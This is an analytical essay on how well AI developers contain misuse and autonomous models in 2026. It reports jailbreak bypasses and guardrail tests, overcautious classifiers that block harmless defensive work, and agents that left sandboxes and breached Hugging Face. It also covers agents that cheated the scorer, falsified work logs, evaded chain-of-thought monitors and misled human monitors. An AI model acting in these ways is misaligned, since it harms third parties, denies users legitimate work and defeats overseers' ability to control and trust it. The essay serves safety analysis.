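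The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI built the tests from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, which it acknowledges is why those models score so badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned to do more than recognise old attacks. Astra's high scores are therefore evidence of some general improvement, but they probably overstate its size.

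SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The safeguards stopped 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests still got an answer, though some of those answers may have been of little use to an attacker. The safeguards also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is a substantial burden for biologists.

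Four private testing firms attacked Astra with more information than an ordinary user has, including which layer of the defences had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The company says it has since taken measures against these jailbreaks.

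Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have a guardrail that cannot be broken. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this type, and aims to ensure that finding them takes substantial resources. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant. If "contain" in the first premise means blocking every jailbreak, both companies accept that premise, and their public statements to that effect also settle the second. But they dispute that an imperfect guardrail must fail at its job.

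### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, off the market over a single reported bypass. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also gave Fable's cyber classifiers a larger safety margin than on any previous model, so that they would block many requests that were probably harmless.

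On the evening of 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The directive also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but they had so far given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic accepted that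 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The report came from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work within its safety margin, and to none of the unusual hacking ability that the classifiers were meant to guard.

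Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained at launch that Fable was too restrictive.

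By a simple count of bypasses, the guardrail failed, because it let through a kind of request that Anthropic had meant it to block. But if weaker models could do the same work, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the remaining harm was close to zero. What an attacker gains is a better measure of danger than the number of bypasses, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound.

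Anthropic made that comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. It says researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be valuable support, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion. FAR.AI's results, published four weeks after Fable's return, are more independent. They are consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though they cannot show how serious the Amazon bypass was.

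Anthropic responded to a bypass it considered harmless by blocking additional harmless work. A government that treats every bypass as a reason for suspension will push any developer to do this, because another suspension would hurt the developer far more than annoying some programmers. Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would take account of how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack a technique works for, how much effort it requires and how easy it is to find out about. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored low on capability gained.

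### Guardrails that hamper defenders

Strict cyber guardrails often do the most harm to the people who protect computer systems. A security team has to find a flaw before repairing it, and may write an exploit to check that the danger is real.

OpenAI has measured how much of this work its safeguards prevent. The Astra system card gives the share of tasks that each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue, a more permissive level of access that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

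| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Mock attacks to test a system's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With ordinary access, Astra almost never helps a defender prove that a flaw is exploitable, although it is very good at proving this. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But OpenAI still withholds a great deal from approved users. On a separate set of more open-ended cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue.

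These figures show that restricted access works roughly as intended, but it disadvantages defenders who have not enrolled. Organisations must apply, individuals must verify their identity, and OpenAI is admitting them in phases. A small company that discovers an intruder in its network may not have time to enrol, and would have to manage with the restricted model or use a less guarded one. The intruder can also use a less guarded model, without worrying about whether that is legal.

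OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. They may slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work, and even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. The company's outside advisers had already considered this problem for GPT-5.5, and recommended that many kinds of authorised research remain generally available if users are working on their own or open-source software and the results are limited to things like patches and tests. OpenAI reported in that model's system card that the advisers thought some advanced techniques were too sensitive for the public but important for verified defenders.

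A guardrail that hampers defenders can increase the harm it is supposed to reduce, because unrepaired flaws remain open to attackers. To detect this, a developer would need to know both how many attacks the guardrail blocked and how many vulnerabilities went unrepaired because its model refused to help. The second number is much harder to measure.

### Open-weight models

All the results so far depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which developers of open-weight models give up. Removing such a model's refusal training is cheap and quick. AISI cites a paper by Dmitrii Volkov whose title puts the time needed for Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, at "minutes".

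AISI's timed tests support this. Experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but closed models from companies that had invested little in safeguards took about as long to break as open-weight models. A closed model is safer against misuse only if its developer uses the control it has kept, although a careless developer can still improve its defences later.

Besides filtering dangerous material out of the training data, researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards resistant to tampering, so that retraining it for harmful purposes is slow and expensive. The two approaches overlap, because a model that never learned the dangerous material has to be taught it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), a paper that AISI cites, presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

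Filtering training data has produced more encouraging results, though UK AISI is more cautious about them than Bengio and colleagues are. It sees early evidence that removing certain data can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the technique will be in practice. Overall, it has seen less progress in safeguarding open-weight models than closed ones, even in exploratory academic work.

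Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Leaving out papers on enhancing viruses may do little harm to a general-purpose assistant. But it is hard to see how a developer could leave out the knowledge needed for hacking and still produce a model that programs well, because much of that knowledge is needed to find and fix flaws. A user could also give a filtered model some of the missing documents, so filtering probably protects best where the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or takes long training to absorb.

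These limits affect closed models too, because a guardrail on Claude or ChatGPT achieves less once an unguarded model can do the same things. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has also fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to reach a dangerous level, including some with no interest in safeguards.

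AISI therefore sees strong guardrails on the leading models mainly as a way to gain time. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. In that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare for new biological threats. Four to eight months may be enough to patch a widely used program, but developing a vaccine or replacing a power grid's control systems usually takes longer.

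## How well developers contain models that act on their own

Misuse guardrails protect against people, who have to ask a model for what they want and risk losing their accounts. A model that acts on its own can do damage that nobody asked for. If it has a task and the tools to work on it, it may break into somebody else's computers because that is the easiest way to finish. A classifier that looks for malicious requests will not help, because the request was legitimate, and the model may find the gap in its containment by itself.

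The danger also starts earlier than public misuse, which can't happen before release, because a model can leave its sandbox during training or testing. The developer knows least about the model at that stage and has often switched off the misuse guardrails to measure what it can do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models without the classifiers that guard its public products. (An agent here is one copy of a model, running with software tools.) The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other way of getting the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

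OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's research systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

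Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

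The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had exercises that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat that produced the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the following days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

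OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the motive for the attack. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had little time to check the classifications.

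Neither motive is malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But the agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One agent noted this and concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but METR found none that tried.

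### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and notified law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

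On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, which agents were by then also attacking. On 20 July investigators connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. OpenAI had done nothing deliberate to end it. Many of the agents had stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

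Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. Security staff then found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they rebuilt it and blocked the route. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

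Several layers of containment had therefore failed. The sandboxes relied on a shared service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs. When people noticed something, the information did not reach those who could have acted on it.

OpenAI argues that safeguards it already had, or has since built, would have worked. It says the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents can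 share what they find. By a crude estimate, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face login credentials and posted them for all the others.

### Other incidents in 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported this problem. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has reported models escaping sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

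By early August UK AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took only two. These counts do not establish that Mythos behaves worse, because a fair comparison would have to account for how many runs each model had and how difficult the tasks were. But the tests do show that unauthorised behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's research model or to its test environment.

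### Carelessness or a widening gap

Much about these incidents looks like ordinary bad security. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI gave its agents impossible exercises and a poorly isolated shared service, then carried on after several alarms. The Hugging Face credentials that the agents found were already public. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). On this view, which the *New York Post*'s sources share, developers need better engineering and more discipline, and already know how to provide both.

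Others see a widening gap between what models can do and what their developers can control. The agents found flaws that the makers of widely used software did not know about, divided the work among themselves and regained internet access within a day or two of OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable.

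The two explanations are compatible. Human intruders also exploit simple security mistakes, and every large organisation has a few. A mistake that was harmless when a model could not find it becomes dangerous when thousands of persistent copies are searching for it. The first premise depends on whether developers can remove such mistakes faster than models improve at finding them.

The incidents alone cannot settle this, because a list of escapes leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. The number of escapes per thousand comparable runs, before and after a developer improved its containment, would be more useful evidence. If the rate fell and stayed low as new models arrived, carelessness would be the better explanation, but if it rose again with each new model, the gap would be real. Developers could also run older models in a copy of the July environment. If those models escaped too,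 the environment was the main cause, and if they failed, the newer models' greater capability made the difference.

METR has proposed that future investigations examine whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder. METR's own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could not cover these questions. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out in the report.

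The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse some 1,300 transcripts because most were far too long to read in full. They acknowledge that its analysis was often unreliable. They also could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

### Reward hacking

A model might try to leave its sandbox partly because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts many tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. The reward depends on what a scoring program can measure, which is never exactly what the developer wants. A model that gets the reward without doing the task as intended is reward hacking. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models do this to some extent.

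Most cases are simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Others resemble the July attack on a small scale. OpenAI found that one agent, told during training to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had gained access to the original and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Another agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, which its tools did not allow. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and also earned a reward.

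When OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the attack, it found that such cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. Its agents also rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a problem, the more likely they were to try something forbidden. OpenAI had trained the model to persist because persistence is valuable in long projects. But when a task is impossible, cheating is the only way to succeed, and a model that keeps trying is more likely to resort to it.

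OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but some slip through as tasks become more complicated and models more capable. It also finds reward hacks hard to distinguish from legitimate shortcuts, since an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a user wants. And its training runs are so large that it struggles to ensure every task can be solved in the intended way.

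This makes the problem harder to solve than if carelessness were the only cause. A company can fix a badly configured sandbox in a few days, but it does not yet know how to train a highly capable model to reliably stay within the sandbox's limits. Until it does, its barriers have to withstand a model that may be looking for weaknesses.

METR also found clear signs in at least 20% of the transcripts that agents wanted to tamper with the records of their own work, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications that METR spotted were small tests, apparently in preparation for deceiving the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

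### Reading a model's reasoning

Most of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This reasoning is often candid. In July the agents openly discussed cheating, and METR saw no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, even as they planned to falsify the record of their actions. Developers can have a second model read the chain of thought while the first is working and raise an alarm if it mentions, say, breaking into another company's servers. OpenAI has made this monitoring a central part of its response to the attack.

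Chain-of-thought monitoring assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects what it will do. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to keep watch on agents, according to Gizmodo. A little over a year later, OpenAI reported in the model card for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

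OpenAI's safety overview for Astra adds that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it measures ability rather than inclination. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which it takes as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A complicated attack might still require a model to write down its plans.

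OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) therefore suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. But if monitors miss more violations, a low count is weaker evidence that a model is safe, unless the developer can check what the model did in some other way. OpenAI can check actions as well as reasoning, but actions may reveal an attack only once it is under way.

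Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal processing so it can do more work without writing it down. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might."

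### What developers and their staff admit

OpenAI warns in its technical report that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust. Altman said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Together with what OpenAI has published about reward hacking and Astra, these statements amount to an admission that it cannot yet reliably train misbehaviour out of its models or count on seeing it in their reasoning.

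OpenAI says its models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems "absent sufficient safeguards". This implies that sufficient safeguards exist or soon will, and OpenAI has not admitted that its models are impossible to contain. Anthropic was more confident in August, when it told Axios that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour. The companies know that their present methods have serious gaps, but they do not say they believe the gaps are permanent.

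In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies' most powerful unreleased models could ever be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report described a widening gap between what the top systems can do and what humans can control. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

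The sources said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also said that controlling the systems had been difficult or even impossible in some tests. One researcher said that if developers kept making models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

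OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither reply, as quoted, contradicts what the employees said.

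Anthropic's point about internal models matters because developers use models they have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but said this was normal for an exploratory version and did not cite danger as the reason. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the model can still escape from the company's own systems.

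The employees' testimony is hard to weigh. Two dozen people are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. Readers cannot tell how many worked with the models directly or whether they were describing the same few tests. But anonymity lets people speak without risking their jobs, and some of what they said fits the published evidence on reward hacking and on Astra. Their claim that models deliberately mislead human monitors goes further than METR's July findings, in which agents seemed to be trying to fool a machine. If the claim is accurate, the problem has worsened since then.

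Outsiders cannot assess how dangerous the unreleased models are because, as Inc. Russia observes, their details are secret. Even METR's investigators, working inside OpenAI at its invitation, could not query the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had encrypted the model and told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

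## What a public warning of danger can be for

Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model, so they have to judge its dangers largely by what its developer tells them. The developer may warn them because it is worried. It may also want to attract customers, draw attention away from other issues, encourage laws that benefit it, or discourage competitors. Each of these five motives would lead the developer to act differently, although a single warning can fit several of them.

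### Five readings

A company that warns out of sincere caution believes its warning and wants people to act on it, so its warnings should be specific, reach the people who can reduce the danger, and include faults that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor fits this description well, because customers would not want a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

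Newport sets a stricter test, arguing that a company that truly expected its products to cause widespread harm would stop making them and use all its resources to stop every other laboratory. But a company that expects its competitors to carry on may think it can do more good by continuing to develop AI itself. The test would also make motives harder to tell apart, because a company that did everything it could to stop other laboratories would behave just like one that wanted to get rid of its rivals.

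A warning can also advertise a product's power. Newport calls this "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the AI companies' conduct is, but also why Ford would never try it. A truck catches fire because of a defect, whereas a model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous because of a skill that customers will pay for. If warnings are advertisements, we would expect companies to stress dangers that come from ability, say little about those that come from poor workmanship, and time their warnings for product launches and fundraising.

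A company might instead want to distract people from harm it is already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists copyright and surveillance among the questions that talk of extinction helps companies avoid. If that is the motive, we would expect warnings to concern the distant future and to become more frequent when lawmakers or courts turn to present harms. Recent warnings about hacking and lost jobs fit this explanation poorly, since they concern harm that is close or has already begun.

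A company that warns of danger to get favourable rules needs lawmakers who are worried enough to act and who trust it enough to ask its advice. It can be expected to pair its warnings with proposals that cost it less than they cost its competitors, and to oppose rules that would make the public safer at its own expense. It would not necessarily want fewer developers, because a law that limited what AI companies owe the victims of an accident would benefit it even if it had many competitors.

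Strategic deterrence succeeds only if someone who would have built a similar system decides not to. A company attempting it should address would-be builders, their investors and their suppliers, and emphasize how hard and expensive it is to build such a system safely. It should keep quiet about how capable its model is and how much money it makes.

Advertising and deterrence therefore conflict. An advertiser wants as much attention as possible, and wants each purchase to make other customers afraid of being left behind. But investors also learn from that publicity that there is a large market to enter, which a company trying to deter competitors would rather they didn't notice. A company that publishes record test scores alongside its warnings gives competitors a target. An account of a sandbox escape and the resulting legal bills would deter them more effectively but attract fewer customers.

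One announcement can serve several purposes. Suppose a company reveals that its new model can break into banks' computer systems, offers it only to vetted customers and asks for a law that requires testing. Banks learn that they should repair their systems, and investors learn that the model is powerful. Reporters who might have asked about copyright ask about hacking instead. Lawmakers get a proposal to work from, and a start-up founder wonders whether she could afford the tests. The company's security staff, marketing department and lobbyists may each have approved the announcement for a different reason, so it may have no single motive.

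Bristow and colleagues add that these warnings also help developers recruit, because work on a technology that could end the world sounds important. They also point out that news organisations profit from the drama, and that academics and charities can accidentally promote corporate interests when they talk about extinction.

### The distraction argument

Critics accuse academics and campaigners, as well as companies, of distraction. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends taking the longer-term danger seriously.

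*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now.

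The paper finds little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the increased worry. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew a Gemini feature that had produced historically inaccurate images. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Attention is also not a fixed quantity, so even if all four effects occurred, concern about one danger could still draw attention to others. According to the paper, there may be some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

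These examples show that present harms still receive attention, but they don't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. He is therefore not a neutral judge of whether such appeals distract people.

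Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants in total. Some participants read five news items about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

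Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the final experiment, every group rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

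A few headlines cannot reproduce years of news coverage, and the participants in these experiments do not decide which bills a legislature debates or which research a foundation funds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people misjudge AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who treat superhuman AI as inevitable shift governments' attention towards speculative risks. But their evidence is a comparison of manifesto-style texts from three camps, which shows what each camp wants, not what governments did in response.

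Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to influence the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They report that tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people confirmed that public concern rises more when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. A company would therefore struggle to distract voters from job losses by talking about extinction, and would do better to talk about job losses if it wanted them to demand regulation.

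### Why an industry might want to be regulated

People who suspect the companies of wanting favourable rules can draw on a long tradition in economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which the state designs and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but people have come to identify the article with the idea.

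Stigler argued that an industry with political power would seek rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a limit on new entrants protects the profits of existing firms. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

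Such rules can look like ordinary public protection. In the early 1930s all American states limited the size and weight of trucks, seemingly to protect roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, and just 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry can gain from regulation. Official procedures are slow and costly, and the political process gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's decisions. Small firms also have more influence than they would in an unregulated market. When the US government rationed oil imports, it gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest 3.8%. A leading AI company that invites regulation therefore cannot be sure the result will favour it.

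Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a less absolute version of Stigler's theory, which the economist Sam Peltzman later proposed. Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition. The United States requires drug makers to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. A law that required testing of AI models could likewise both save lives and entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

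In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how a law can win support from groups with different motives. His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. The Baptists make the moral case in public, while the bootleggers quietly help fund the political effort. Neither group has to deceive the other, and the law is the same whichever group a politician wants to please.

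The details of a law can show whether bootleggers had a hand in it. Yandle observes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption. He looks for stricter standards for newcomers, exemptions for existing producers, and requirements to use a particular technology. A 1977 American law made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Both environmental groups and groups tied to the mining of dirtier coal celebrated the law.

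By Yandle's test, an AI law would be suspicious if it exempted models already on sale or required a type of guardrail that one company owned. A cap on the capability of all models would be less suspicious, because it would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, much as a ban that actually stopped Sunday drinking would hurt the bootleggers.

Yandle has applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, which examines Altman's request to the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI systems. Yandle considers this a Baptist's appeal that may well be altruistic ("who can know?"), but he also sees Altman as a potential bootlegger, because a company that moves first can help set the standards for everyone else. The original theory assigns the two roles to different people. When one person might be playing both,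 the theory can show what he stands to gain but not whether he believes what he is saying. Yandle also warns that, under licensing, major new AI developments might come only from countries and firms that refused to follow the rules, so a licensing law could move developers elsewhere without reducing their number.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, interprets AI safety rules in a similar way. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, and adds that companies may help write the rules because they expect worse ones if they stay away. The Institute would rather have private standards bodies and insurers govern AI. Incumbents would then have no law to shape, but this approach relies on customers noticing and punishing unsafe products, which is hard when the harm falls on somebody else.

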